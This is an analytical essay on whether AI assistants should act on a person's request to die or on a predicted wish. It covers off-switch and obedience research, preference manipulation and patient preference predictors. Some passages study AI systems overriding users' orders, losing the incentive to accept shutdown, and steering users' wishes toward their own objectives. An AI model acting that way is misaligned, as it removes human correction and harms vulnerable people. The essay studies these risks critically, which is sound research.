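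A machine that relied on revealed preferences might instead infer that Anna and Ben both want to live. Suppose Anna has accepted treatment every day for months and last week booked a concert for the spring, while Ben is still applying for jobs. Anna may have accepted treatment only because nobody offered her an alternative, and booking a concert is weak evidence about a choice she had not yet faced. If Ben had once tried to end his life, the same method would count the attempt as evidence that he prefers death, whatever state he was in at the time.

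A machine that follows informed preferences would have to work out what Ben would want if he could see past this month, which is probably to live. It would also have to find out whether better pain relief would change Anna's mind, and follow her wish if it wouldn't. This approach fits most people's judgement of the two cases best, but nobody can observe an informed preference, so the machine has to estimate it. An estimate based on what sensible people usually want can easily become hard paternalism.

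Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the first two kinds in an experiment on gambling choices. Their 267 participants made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent that saw only the earlier choices predicted 74 percent of each person's later ones, and an agent that saw only the instructions predicted 71 percent. Two past choices were enough to predict as well as the instructions did. When participants had to pick one of the agents to act for them, they picked the better one about as often as they would have by guessing.

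People can describe their own preferences badly, even about small sums of money. That is a reason to ask Anna more questions before acting on what she says. It is not a reason to rely on her past choices instead, because the agent in the experiment learned from choices much like those it later predicted, and Anna has never made a choice of this kind.

### The off-switch game

The best-known argument for having a machine leave decisions to people comes from research on whether it would let them switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagined a robot whose only goal is to do what is good for a particular human. The robot is considering an action but is unsure of its value to her, which they call U. It has three options:

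1. It acts at once, and the human gets U.
2. It switches itself off, and she gets 0.
3. It tells her what it plans and waits. She either lets it go ahead, which gives her U, or switches it off, which gives her 0.

Suppose Anna's assistant is considering selling her piano. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the sale would be good for her, with a value to her of 5, and a 40 percent chance that it would be bad, with a value of −5. Selling without asking has an average value of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the assistant asks first and Anna knows whether the sale would be good for her, she will agree in the good case and refuse in the bad one, so asking has an average value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.

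The general result is

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over everything the robot is unsure about. On the left, the human knows the real value of U and picks the better of U and 0 each time. On the right, the robot has to choose once, using only the average. In every case max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average can't be smaller than the better of the two averages on the right. If the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

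The waiting robot, which researchers describe as deferring, waits because the human's answer is evidence about U. It does not do what she asks just because she asks it. If it were already certain of U, her answer would add nothing, and if it also expected her to answer wrongly, it would do better by its own estimate to ignore her.

The argument also weakens as the human makes more mistakes. If Anna answered correctly only 60 percent of the time, asking about the piano would be worth no more than selling it at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They add that this reasoning "clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability." Anna's paralysis is therefore no reason to overrule her.

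The main result also assumes that asking has no downside and that the human knows everything the robot knows, and both assumptions matter for her. Freedman and Gleave showed that the result depends on the first, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. Garber and colleagues dropped the second and found that the best joint plan sometimes has the robot act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational. In their example, an assistant has file-deletion code that may not be compatible with the user's computer. Always asking is worth 1 on average, but running the code without asking when a failure would do little damage, and asking otherwise, is worth 1.75.

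They also proved that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. This favours letting Anna decide, because an assistant could tell her about her prognosis and the patterns in her sleep and pain much more easily than she could convey what it is like to live her life.

### When obedience stops paying

Anna would be giving an order, whereas the robot in the off-switch game makes a proposal. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who repeatedly gives a robot orders. She knows what she values, but some of her orders don't serve those values. One robot always obeys, while another estimates her values from her orders so far and does whatever scores best on that estimate.

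If a person never makes mistakes, the best possible robot always obeys her. If she sometimes does, a robot that estimates her values correctly can do better for her than an obedient one, but only by sometimes disobeying. The more mistakes she makes, the more she can eventually gain from such a robot, although it learns her values more slowly because her orders are less reliable evidence of them.

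These gains depend on the robot having a good model of the human. When Milli and colleagues simulated a robot whose model left out some of the things the human cared about, it disobeyed too often, and the human could end up worse off than if it had always obeyed. Adding irrelevant things to the model did much less harm and made the robot more obedient. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

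They also suggested a way for a robot to detect a bad model. The robot obeys for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks how often its own estimate would have led it to do the same thing. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something, so the robot keeps obeying.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, likewise showed that a programmer's error in a robot's model can remove the robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command. A comment on the LessWrong post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives the example of an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. If the person asks for chocolate, the AI won't change its estimate, because it can attribute the request to a bias against admitting plain tastes. An assistant could similarly dismiss Anna's request as a symptom.

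### What a request to die changes

None of these researchers applied their models to a request to die. This report does, but the models fit such a request badly.

In the off-switch game, the human makes the final decision and can use it to stop the machine. Letting her decide therefore also preserves the chance to change course later. When Anna asks to die, obeying her would mean taking an irreversible step, so the machine cannot both obey her and preserve that chance.

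In Milli and colleagues' model, a robot that obeys a bad order does some harm in one round but starts the next with a better estimate of what the person wants. Anna couldn't correct an assistant that had misunderstood her first request to die and obeyed it. Erring on the side of obedience is sensible when most mistakes are recoverable, but her death would be permanent.

Both papers also use the usual model of human error, which assumes that people make mistakes at random and make fewer as the stakes rise. That may be reasonable for pianos, but despair can distort the choice between life and death more than any other. A machine using this model would therefore put the most trust in what may be Ben's least reliable choice.

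Disobedience isn't a safe default either. If the assistant's model of Anna covered pain and lifespan but left out privacy, or her horror of being fed by strangers, her request would look like a mistake to the assistant. This missing-information problem, which also appeared in the simulations, would lead it to override a valid wish.

Newer designs treat irreversible acts separately, but mostly to restrain a machine that acts without approval. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes an agent with five goals in strict order of priority: letting the human decide, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and being useful. This agent would never end Anna's life on its own initiative. But once she had approved the act, it would favour going ahead, because letting the human decide ranks above avoiding irreversible effects.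 Nayebi also proves that an agent can accept every correction and still do its user more harm than good. His guarantee of a net benefit assumes a vigilant human who stops the agent whenever stopping has the better expected result, and Ben may not be that vigilant at three in the morning.

The machine could also ask someone else. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that when some mistakes are irreparable, a learning agent must in general either ask a mentor constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. If the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often. Anna can't be the mentor, because the doubt is about her own request, so it would have to be someone like a clinician. But clinicians can disagree about capacity, which leaves the agent no settled way of deciding to learn, so it might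 need to keep asking.

Irreversibility alone can't determine how the machine should treat the request. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents by what can be restored or compensated afterwards, and treats this separately from how severe an action is and whether anyone has authorised it. A valid request from Anna would bear on whether the machine is authorised to act, but it wouldn't make her death any more reversible.

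### What a check is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a check could help. The values are invented. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that a person's wish to die is valid. Acting on a valid wish gains 10, acting on an invalid one loses 100, and refusing counts as 0. Acting at once is then worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

which is slightly worse than refusing, even though nine in ten such wishes are valid.

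Now suppose the machine first arranges a check with the same pass rates as the test for 1,000 applicants, 90 percent of valid wishes and 20 percent of invalid ones. Waiting costs each person with a valid wish 1, in suffering or lost time. The check gains 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 from valid wishes that pass and loses 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 from invalid ones that pass. The delay costs 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The total is

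8.1 − 2 − 0.9 = 5.2

A perfect, instant check would be worth 9, which is the left side of the off-switch inequality for these numbers. The right side is 0. An imperfect, slow check is therefore still worth more than half as much as a perfect one.

| Scenario | Act at once | Check first | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | −1 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Delay costs 7 | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Check completed in advance, so delay costs nothing | −1 | 6.1 | 0 |
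| Probability of a valid wish 0.95, delay costs 4 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Probability of a valid wish 0.99 | 8.9 | 7.7 | 0 |
| Acting on an invalid wish loses 1,000 | −91 | −12.8 | 0 |

Delaying to check a request can become cruel. At the starting probability, refusing has the highest value once the harm from delay exceeds about 6.8, as it might for someone in agony with a few days left, even though nine in ten of the people refused would have had valid wishes. A faster or earlier check would reduce the harm from delay. If clinicians had assessed Anna before her suffering became severe, the delay would do her little harm, though they would still need to confirm that nothing had changed.

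In the other case, the wish is so likely to be valid that checking does more harm than it prevents. At a probability of 0.95, this is true once the harm from delay exceeds about 3.2. At 0.99, checking is slightly harmful overall even if the delay does no harm, because the check wrongly refuses one valid wish in ten. A fourth or fifth assessment of someone whom several clinicians have already found to have capacity could well be cruel in this way.

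Letting a machine skip the check whenever its own estimate was high enough would be dangerous. If delay counts as a loss of 1, acting at once becomes better than checking when the probability that the wish is valid reaches about 0.976. A machine that estimated 0.99 when the true probability was 0.9 would act at once and do worse than if it had refused everyone. Nobody can measure the validity of a wish that precisely, since there is no gold standard for capacity. This is a strong argument for a fixed rule that requires the check and that the machine can't waive, however high its estimate.

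The last row is closer to Ben's case, since he could lose decades of life. Even if his wish had a 90 percent chance of being valid, which is far too high an estimate, this check would wrongly approve too many requests to be worth using. Even with a better test, Ben would still need help to stay alive.

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open quasi-option value. *Metis AI* (2026) traces the idea to Arrow and Fisher, who argued in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain, being able to respond to new information is valuable in itself. *Metis AI* argues that standard AI systems will underrate this value because they treat a decision as a single calculation. But waiting can close options too. If Anna loses capacity while the assistant waits, she loses the chance to decide for herself.

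### Evidence or authority?

So far Anna's wish has counted as evidence about what would be good for her. Many philosophers hold instead that a valid wish settles the matter, within limits, because the life is hers. Groll argues in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* that one can do what a person wants because he wants it and still disrespect his will. A parent who lets a child wear odd shoes to avoid a tantrum does what the child wants because the child wants it, but doesn't treat her as having the right to decide. An assistant that obeyed Anna only because her request had raised its estimate of U would treat her similarly.

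The two views differ most clearly when the machine is certain. Suppose a very accurate system concluded that death would be good for Anna, who hadn't asked to die. It would still need her permission, because only Anna can waive her claim not to be killed, however good death would be for her. The view that her wish is only evidence can't explain this. In the off-switch game, a robot certain that its action would benefit a person has no reason to wait for her answer, so on that view asking Anna would be pointless.

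Her authority also limits what the machine may do when it disagrees with her. If her refusal of treatment is valid, the assistant may not continue treatment just because it confidently predicts that she would enjoy another year. Position papers on AI design now debate how far a machine should follow such predictions. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) objects that many assistants reduce autonomy to following prompts, and proposes training them for users' long-term well-being. This would help Ben, whose words tonight may be a poor guide to his interests. But *Positive Alignment* (2026), which also wants AI to support human flourishing, leaves open when a system may resist what a user says they want and who may define flourishing. If a company defined flourishing as staying alive, Anna could never validly refuse anything that kept her alive.

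Checks are still needed under the authority view, because only a valid wish has this authority and the machine can't assume that a wish is valid. The view does change how a refusal should be valued. The calculation above counted every refusal as 0, which suits a request for assisted dying, since nobody has a general duty to grant one. But refusing to stop treatment wrongs a patient who has validly refused it, so the assistant can't treat inaction as neutral. If that wrong counts as −20, continuing treatment regardless is worth −18 on the starting values, while checking first is still worth 3.4.

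### A good assistant instead of a preference matcher

Some critics think preferences are the wrong target altogether. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from deeper values, which they can't always weigh on a single scale. Anna may value both independence and time with her son without being able to say how much of one she would trade for the other. A machine that turned these values into one number would invent a precision they don't have. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related objection to the off-switch approach. The robot in these games is uncertain which utility function, or numerical ranking of outcomes, the human has, but it always assumes that she has one.

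Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question the use of informed preferences as a guide. They work well when people change their minds because they have learned something. But people's values can also change without new information, and those values can adapt to bad circumstances. Someone who comes to accept paralysis may have found a new way to live well or may have lowered their expectations. Someone who asks to die in a badly run care home may be adapting too. More facts wouldn't show which set of values the machine should follow.

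One proposal is to align a machine with the standards of its role, which society would have to agree on. Under this proposal, a good assistant is open about its uncertainty and respects a person's values. When the person faces a hard choice, it helps them make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best.

This describes how Anna's assistant should talk to her better than anything in the off-switch game does. The assistant would give her the facts, ask what matters to her and not steer her. But the proposal doesn't settle the hardest question, which is whether the assistant should carry out the final act. An assistant can stay neutral while someone chooses, but carrying out the act would make it involved. People who disagree about assisted dying will also disagree about whether a good assistant would do it. Defenders of preference-following can reply that a role written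 by others might suit Anna even less than an imperfect estimate of what she wants.

### Shaping the wish and then obeying it

All of these approaches become less reliable if the machine helps to form the wish. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change what people want. In one example, a system can show a man conspiracy theories. He objects to the first and rates it −100, but once he becomes a believer he rates each further one +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them does best, over three or more steps, by converting him, which leaves him satisfied with something he had wanted to avoid.

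Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. All eight had serious flaws. The researchers did not consider requests to die, but such a request makes several of these flaws worse.

One of the eight methods adds up a person's ratings over time. Suppose Anna would rate each of the next ten weeks at −3. The total is −30 if she lives, but the ratings stop if she dies, so a system that counted the missing weeks as 0 would score better if she died, even if she wanted to live. Under another method, people judge the whole course of events at the end. Carroll and colleagues think that common ways of training chatbots resemble this. Anna couldn't look back on her own death, so her last judgement would be the one she made just before it, after any influence the system had had on her.

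Training a machine on a person's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on what a user endorses at the start. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. A chatbot that followed only Ben's first message could keep bringing up a wish he would otherwise have dropped by morning.

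The most cautious of the eight rules lets the machine act only if every version of the person who could result would rate the action at least as good as doing nothing. This would protect Ben, because a Ben who had recovered would object. It would also stop the machine from helping Anna die, however settled her wish, as long as she could conceivably come to want to live. Carroll and colleagues admit that the rule often permits only inaction. When an assistant runs the equipment that keeps someone alive, it is also unclear what would count as inaction.

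*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes the danger of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves users towards its own objectives and then appears to serve their wishes. This can happen without anyone intending it. A care company might reward an assistant for reducing complaints and costs, and the assistant might learn to respond more warmly when Anna speaks of being a burden than when she makes plans. If she eventually asked to die, the request would be in her own words, and she might pass a test of capacity.

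How strongly current systems can influence people is less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which models became more persuasive when trained on whether they had convinced users. Some studies found gains of about three percentage points from tailoring messages to individuals, while others found little or no effect. These results are averages across users and don't show how months of daily conversation could affect someone who depends on the machine.

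*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting a system's influence on a person's preferences. Designers would compare how those preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed under some baseline, then cap both the total difference and the change at any one step. The baseline is hard to choose because nobody can observe how Anna would have developed without an assistant. The cap could also miss the most important changes because it measures only their size. If Anna was already close to asking for death, a very small influence could lead her to ask, while a much larger change in her taste in music would be harmless.

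A more practical safeguard is to separate the system that talks to Anna every day from any decision to act on her wish. Someone with no stake in that system could ask her when she first thought of dying, who raised it and what she had wanted before, without the assistant answering for her. The assistant's records could help with those questions, but its own summary would not be independent evidence. If the wish first appeared after the assistant had begun to talk about death, even a firm, clearly expressed request would need much closer examination.

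## May a machine act on an earlier or predicted wish when the person can no longer speak?

While Anna can decide for herself, a clinician can ask her what she wants and who has influenced her. If her illness takes that ability away, somebody has to rely on what she said earlier or work out what she would have said. The law usually sets an order for this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. Doctors and relatives first follow the patient's advance directive. If there isn't one, they try to make the choice the patient would have made, which lawyers call substituted judgment. If they know too little about the patient to do that, they choose what would be best for the patient. Software could take part in the first two steps, by applying a directive or predicting a choice.

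### Instructions from an earlier self

A directive is hardest to follow when the patient no longer seems to agree with it. Suppose Anna signs a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she ever has severe dementia. She later develops it, but plainly enjoys her days. Ronald Dworkin's *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) defended following such directives.

Dworkin argued that we should respect people's decisions, even ones that look bad for them, because autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values. People also usually know their own interests best, but that reason alone would give Anna's directive little weight, because people are poor judges of conditions they have never experienced. Nor would it explain why we respect choices that people know are against their interests, as when a patient gives up treatment so that someone else can have it. Severe dementia destroys the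 ability to shape a life by one's own values, but Anna had that ability when she made her directive, and the way her life ends is part of the life she was shaping. Dworkin called the authority her earlier decision still has "precedent autonomy".

Dworkin tested the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he begs while of sound mind, Dworkin thought doctors should give him the blood, however sure they are that he will regret it tomorrow. If he begs after an accident has deranged him, giving him the blood would violate his autonomy. He wants the blood in both cases, so the difference must be whether he can still cancel his earlier decision, a capacity that a patient with severe dementia has lost. Dworkin admitted that this has "austere consequences", because such a patient may plead to live and respecting the patient's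 autonomy would mean refusing. He wrote that people might have good reasons to give in, but they would be acting against the patient's autonomy.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin added a distinction between experiential interests, such as enjoying music, and critical interests, which concern whether what a person cares about happens. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Similarly, Anna could still have an interest in avoiding life with dementia after she had stopped caring about it.

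Rebecca Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replied that others should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) explains that the earlier self may be a poor guide, citing research showing that people often overestimate how much illness and injury would reduce their well-being. Patients with dementia often adapt, and many forget the values behind their directives. She would have doctors and families judge how each option would affect the patient now, and reject those that would cause pain or distress.

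*Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* answers that people make decisions all the time without knowing how they will turn out, so ignoring a directive for that reason is paternalistic. This is a fair reply, but people who make other uninformed decisions can usually change their minds as they learn more. On Dworkin's view, a patient who discovers that life with dementia is better than she feared has already lost the power to revise her instructions.

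Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputed Dworkin's claim that such patients have lost the capacity for autonomy. She separated the ability to value things from the ability to act on those values. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still care about her family or about helping others, but be too confused to work out how to act on this. Jaworska thinks the person deciding for the patient should work that out for her, and that the patient's present values should prevail over an older wish to die as long as she can still value things.

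Jaworska's test is probably the most useful of the three in practice, because it relies on something that people close to the patient can observe. It is also the hardest to apply for software that only compares a document with a diagnosis. Anna's assistant might notice that she brightens when her son arrives, and doctors should hear about that. But her life could depend on the judgement of whether she values his company or merely finds it soothing, and an assistant shouldn't make that judgement alone.

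All three positions assume that the patient is still the same person. If Anna were not, her directive would be one person's instruction about another person's life. Dworkin believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but conceded that many of his conclusions would fail if it didn't.

### The Dutch prosecution

In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a woman with severe dementia, relying on her advance directive. Wijsbek and Nys (2022) report in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* that prosecutors charged the doctor with ending a life on request and, as an alternative, with murder. It was the first prosecution of a doctor for euthanasia since the Dutch law of 2002. A medical disciplinary court and the committees that review euthanasia had both criticised the doctor. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019) explain in *First prosecution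 of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* that the concerns were mainly about the wording of the directive, but also about the lack of communication with the patient and the absence of any oral confirmation that she wanted to die.

The criminal court acquitted the doctor on 11 September 2019. In 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that doctors may act on a written directive even when a patient with severe dementia can no longer express the wish, according to *No (true) right to die*. The directive can replace the oral request, but the requirement of unbearable suffering still applies. A contented patient would therefore not qualify, whatever she had written, though Dworkin's argument contains no exception for contented patients.

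Few Dutch doctors use this permission. Of the 8,720 assisted deaths in 2022, six were of patients with advanced dementia whose doctors relied on a directive. Another 282 were of patients with dementia who could still make the request themselves. In *Euthanasia in advanced dementia*, Schuurmans, Crol and colleagues (2021) asked Dutch general practitioners about an invented patient who could no longer confirm her earlier wishes. Of the 422 who replied, 178 (42 percent) did not accept that a directive could replace an oral request. Directives that refuse treatment are much less controversial.

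Under Canada's bill, resistance from the patient would stop an assisted death requested in advance. Dworkin would say that this lets a plea with no authority override the patient's authoritative earlier decision. The rule is still sensible for doctors, and even more so for machines, because nobody can check afterwards whether the resistance meant anything.

The wording of an earlier request can be unclear even when the person doesn't resist. Suppose Anna asks to die "when I no longer recognise my son". A program could test whether she can name him in a photograph. But if she can't name him and still reaches for his hand, somebody has to decide what she meant by "recognise".

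### How well relatives guess

Most people never write a directive, so relatives usually have to make a substituted judgment. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies of how well they do this. Researchers in these studies asked patients whether they would want particular treatments in imagined situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and separately asked relatives or other surrogates to predict the patients' answers. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the review covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. More than nine in ten scenarios involved treatment the patient needed to stay alive.

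*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 63 to 72 percent). They were more accurate in scenarios involving the patient's current health (79 percent) and less accurate in those involving dementia (58 percent), where families may most need to guess. One-off conversations about the patient's wishes did not improve their accuracy. According to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know, which is worrying if it means they become more confident without becoming more accurate.

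These figures compare a surrogate's guess with what a healthy or mildly ill person said about an imagined situation. Nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether the guess was right, and every test of software has the same weakness.

### Two designs for a predictor

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative called the Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would ask a large sample of people what treatment they would want in various situations and record their personal characteristics. A model would learn which characteristics go with which answers. When a patient lost capacity, doctors would enter the patient's characteristics, and the model would estimate the probability that the patient would want a given treatment.

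In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed the P4, a personalised version of Rid and Wendler's predictor. Their opening example is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The original predictor might predict that most women like her would not, whereas the P4 might predict from her own writing that she would. Developers would build the P4 by further training a large language model on text by or about her, and could give medical records more weight than, say, her shopping history. The P4 would also estimate how sure she was and how much she would want her family involved.

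| Predictor | What it would learn from |
|---|---|
| Rid and Wendler's | Population surveys that link treatment choices to age, gender, education, religion and similar characteristics, and to people's health, attitudes and experiences |
| P4 using existing material | The patient's emails and posts, past treatment decisions, and conversations with doctors that the patient let them record |
| P4 using direct questions | The patient's own answers about treatment in imagined situations |
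| P4 using choice tasks | A series of trade-offs between things that matter to the patient, perhaps in the form of a game |
| P4 using other people | What relatives and friends say the patient would want |
| Combined P4 | Any of the personal material, on top of a model trained on population data |

The quality of this material varies widely. Many of Ben's messages to a chatbot are about wanting to die. If a road accident left him unconscious, a predictor trained on them might predict that he would refuse treatment. Replying to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say that the P4 should aim at a patient's deeper values rather than choices that come from temporary emotional states or irrational fears. They give the example of a patient who once refused a drip out of fear of needles.

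That is the right aim for Ben, but it makes the system harder to test. Researchers can check whether a system's predictions match what people choose. If the system is meant to depart from choices that are out of character, a mismatch could mean either that the prediction is wrong or that the choice was out of character, and the test can't show which.

### What researchers have tested

The first predictor based on machine learning came from two critics of the P4, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, and their colleagues. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three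 predicted better than the participants' partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6 percent. That is only about level with the 68 percent in the review, and it concerns a single yes-or-no question.

General language models have reached similar accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 samples of people's choices between treatments and asked it to predict other choices. It was right about 70 percent of the time in the two main experiments. In another experiment, accuracy rose from 53 percent with five sample questions to 64 percent with ten, then levelled off.

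*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reported less encouraging results on a related subject, people's moral choices about allocating kidneys. Giving language models 20 examples of a person's choices in a prompt improved their predictions little or not at all. A small model trained on the same 20 examples correctly predicted 82 percent of that person's choices, or 76 percent when people could also be undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information to predict most choices, but the language models did not use it well when it was only in the prompt.

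The highest rate of agreement comes from Singapore. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) built an agent on GPT-4o and had 15 people aged 40 or over train it to speak for them. Participants entered their values and then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each, they first decided whether they would want CPR, then saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons. They said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 percent.

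In nine of those 65 cases, however, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then switched to agree with its recommendation. The agent matched participants' original choices in only 56 cases, or 75 percent. Giving everyone the group's most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53. That comparison uses hindsight and the group was tiny, but it suggests that information about each individual added little to the agent's accuracy. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, cites the 86.7 percent in describing plans to extend the system for people growing old alone. The 75 percent figure is more relevant to that use, because an unconscious patient can't be persuaded to agree with the agent.

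Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of every person. The simulations matched people's answers 85 percent as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is often reported as 85 percent accuracy, but if people repeated 80 percent of their answers, the simulations would have matched 68 percent, the same as the relatives. The researchers did not test the simulations on decisions about treatment at the end of life.

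GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models now, and current ones may well predict better. But however capable a model is, its accuracy will be limited because people aren't fully consistent and many have never thought about the question. As of April 2026, nobody had completed and formally tested the P4 that Earp and colleagues proposed.

### Is a prediction the patient's own choice?

If a future system predicted patients' wishes correctly 95 percent of the time, Dworkin would still deny that its prediction had the authority of a directive, which he would follow even against a patient's pleas. Precedent autonomy requires "evidence of an actual past decision" about the situation the patient is now in. It isn't enough that refusing treatment would fit the way she lived, because autonomy is a right to shape one's own life, and others can't exercise it for her by choosing what fits. He thought guesses about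 what she would have chosen could only help show what would be best for her.

Defenders of prediction can reply that substituted judgment has always involved guessing, and that a daughter respects her mother by deciding as her mother would have. That seems right, but respecting someone's values differs from obeying their decision. The daughter has to take responsibility for the choice in a way she wouldn't if her mother had made it.

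The P4 could sometimes find a decision the person actually made. Earp and colleagues imagine a system that predicts that a man called John would refuse treatment. It supports the prediction with an email he wrote in 1990, which said he would never want to live on unable to communicate, as a friend's father did after a stroke. Earp and colleagues call this a relevant reason but not a decisive one. The email would be more useful to John's family than any predicted probability, because they could read it, consider what he meant and ask whether he ever said anything different. A system that only searched for such statements, without making predictions, might avoid much of the objection.

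*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) describes a second complaint, that a decision should reflect the patient's own values and not what people of the same age, race or income tend to want. On this view, even if 80 percent of women like the patient in the vegetative state would refuse tube feeding, that gives her family no insight into her. Rid and Wendler's defenders can reply that ignoring the statistic doesn't make the decision any more personal. If the family knows nothing else and doctors continue tube feeding by default, the doctors are also applying a general rule to her, perhaps one that most people like her would reject.

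Using personal data addresses part of this complaint, provided the model relies on them. Starke and Jox warned that a language model might instead repeat the most common view in its original training data, which would then look like the patient's own. Developers could test for this by checking how well the model predicts the choices of people with unusual wishes, who have the most to lose from such an error.

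### Errors and families

A system can be accurate on average and still hardly work for one group of patients. If it were right for 75 percent of a group that made up four fifths of patients, and for 50 percent of everyone else, it would still be right 70 percent of the time overall. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, points out that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. Mistrust of medicine and differences in values both contribute to this. A model trained on the records could repeat the effects of mistrust, but if a developer forced it to recommend the orders equally often for each group, it would ignore the differences in values.

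Wrongly predicting that a patient would refuse resuscitation is also worse than the opposite error, because the patient may die before anyone notices, whereas relatives and doctors can still reconsider a wrong decision to treat. Ahmad suggests penalising wrongly predicted refusals more heavily. If they counted as ten times as bad, doctors should act on a predicted refusal only when its probability exceeded about 91 percent. A system with 70 percent accuracy would seldom justify that much confidence. The penalty should still have a limit, because months of treatment that a patient would have hated are also a serious wrong.

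Families might also lose their role because a numerical prediction is hard to dispute. Critics of the P4 fear that relatives who disagree with it will feel they have to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to use the P4 unless the patient had wanted it used, and that people would remain responsible for the decision. They add that a relative's disagreement with the P4 might reveal that the relative was putting their own interests first.

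The Singapore experiment gives the critics some support. When the agent contradicted people about their own wishes, they ended up agreeing with it in nine of 19 cases. A tired son who is only guessing what Anna wants would probably find the agent harder to resist. Doctors could reduce this pressure by writing down what the family thinks, and why, before anyone sees the prediction.

Some patients have no family for a machine to displace. Six of the 15 people in Singapore could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. Without a prediction, a doctor who has never met such a patient may have to decide, so even a mediocre predictor could help.

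### Stopping treatment and ending a life

The case for letting a prediction influence a decision is strongest when a patient depends on treatment. Doctors who keep an unconscious patient on a ventilator are acting on her body without her consent, so continuing needs a justification just as stopping does. Somebody has to choose, and they should consider good evidence of what she would have wanted. If the prediction agrees with what her family and doctors know of her, it can properly help tip the decision towards withdrawing treatment. It still doesn't replace her stated wish. It is evidence for the people who must make the decision and answer for it, and an assistant that stopped the equipment on its own prediction would leave them out.

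Ending the life of a patient who can survive without such equipment is different. If consent works as a waiver, only she can release someone from the duty not to kill her, and a prediction that she would have done so doesn't release anyone. A bank that could predict with 99 percent accuracy that a customer would accept a loan still couldn't sign the contract for her. There is also no need to choose between two intrusions here. Doctors can relieve her suffering as well as they can, and they don't breach any duty she could have imposed on them by not killing her.

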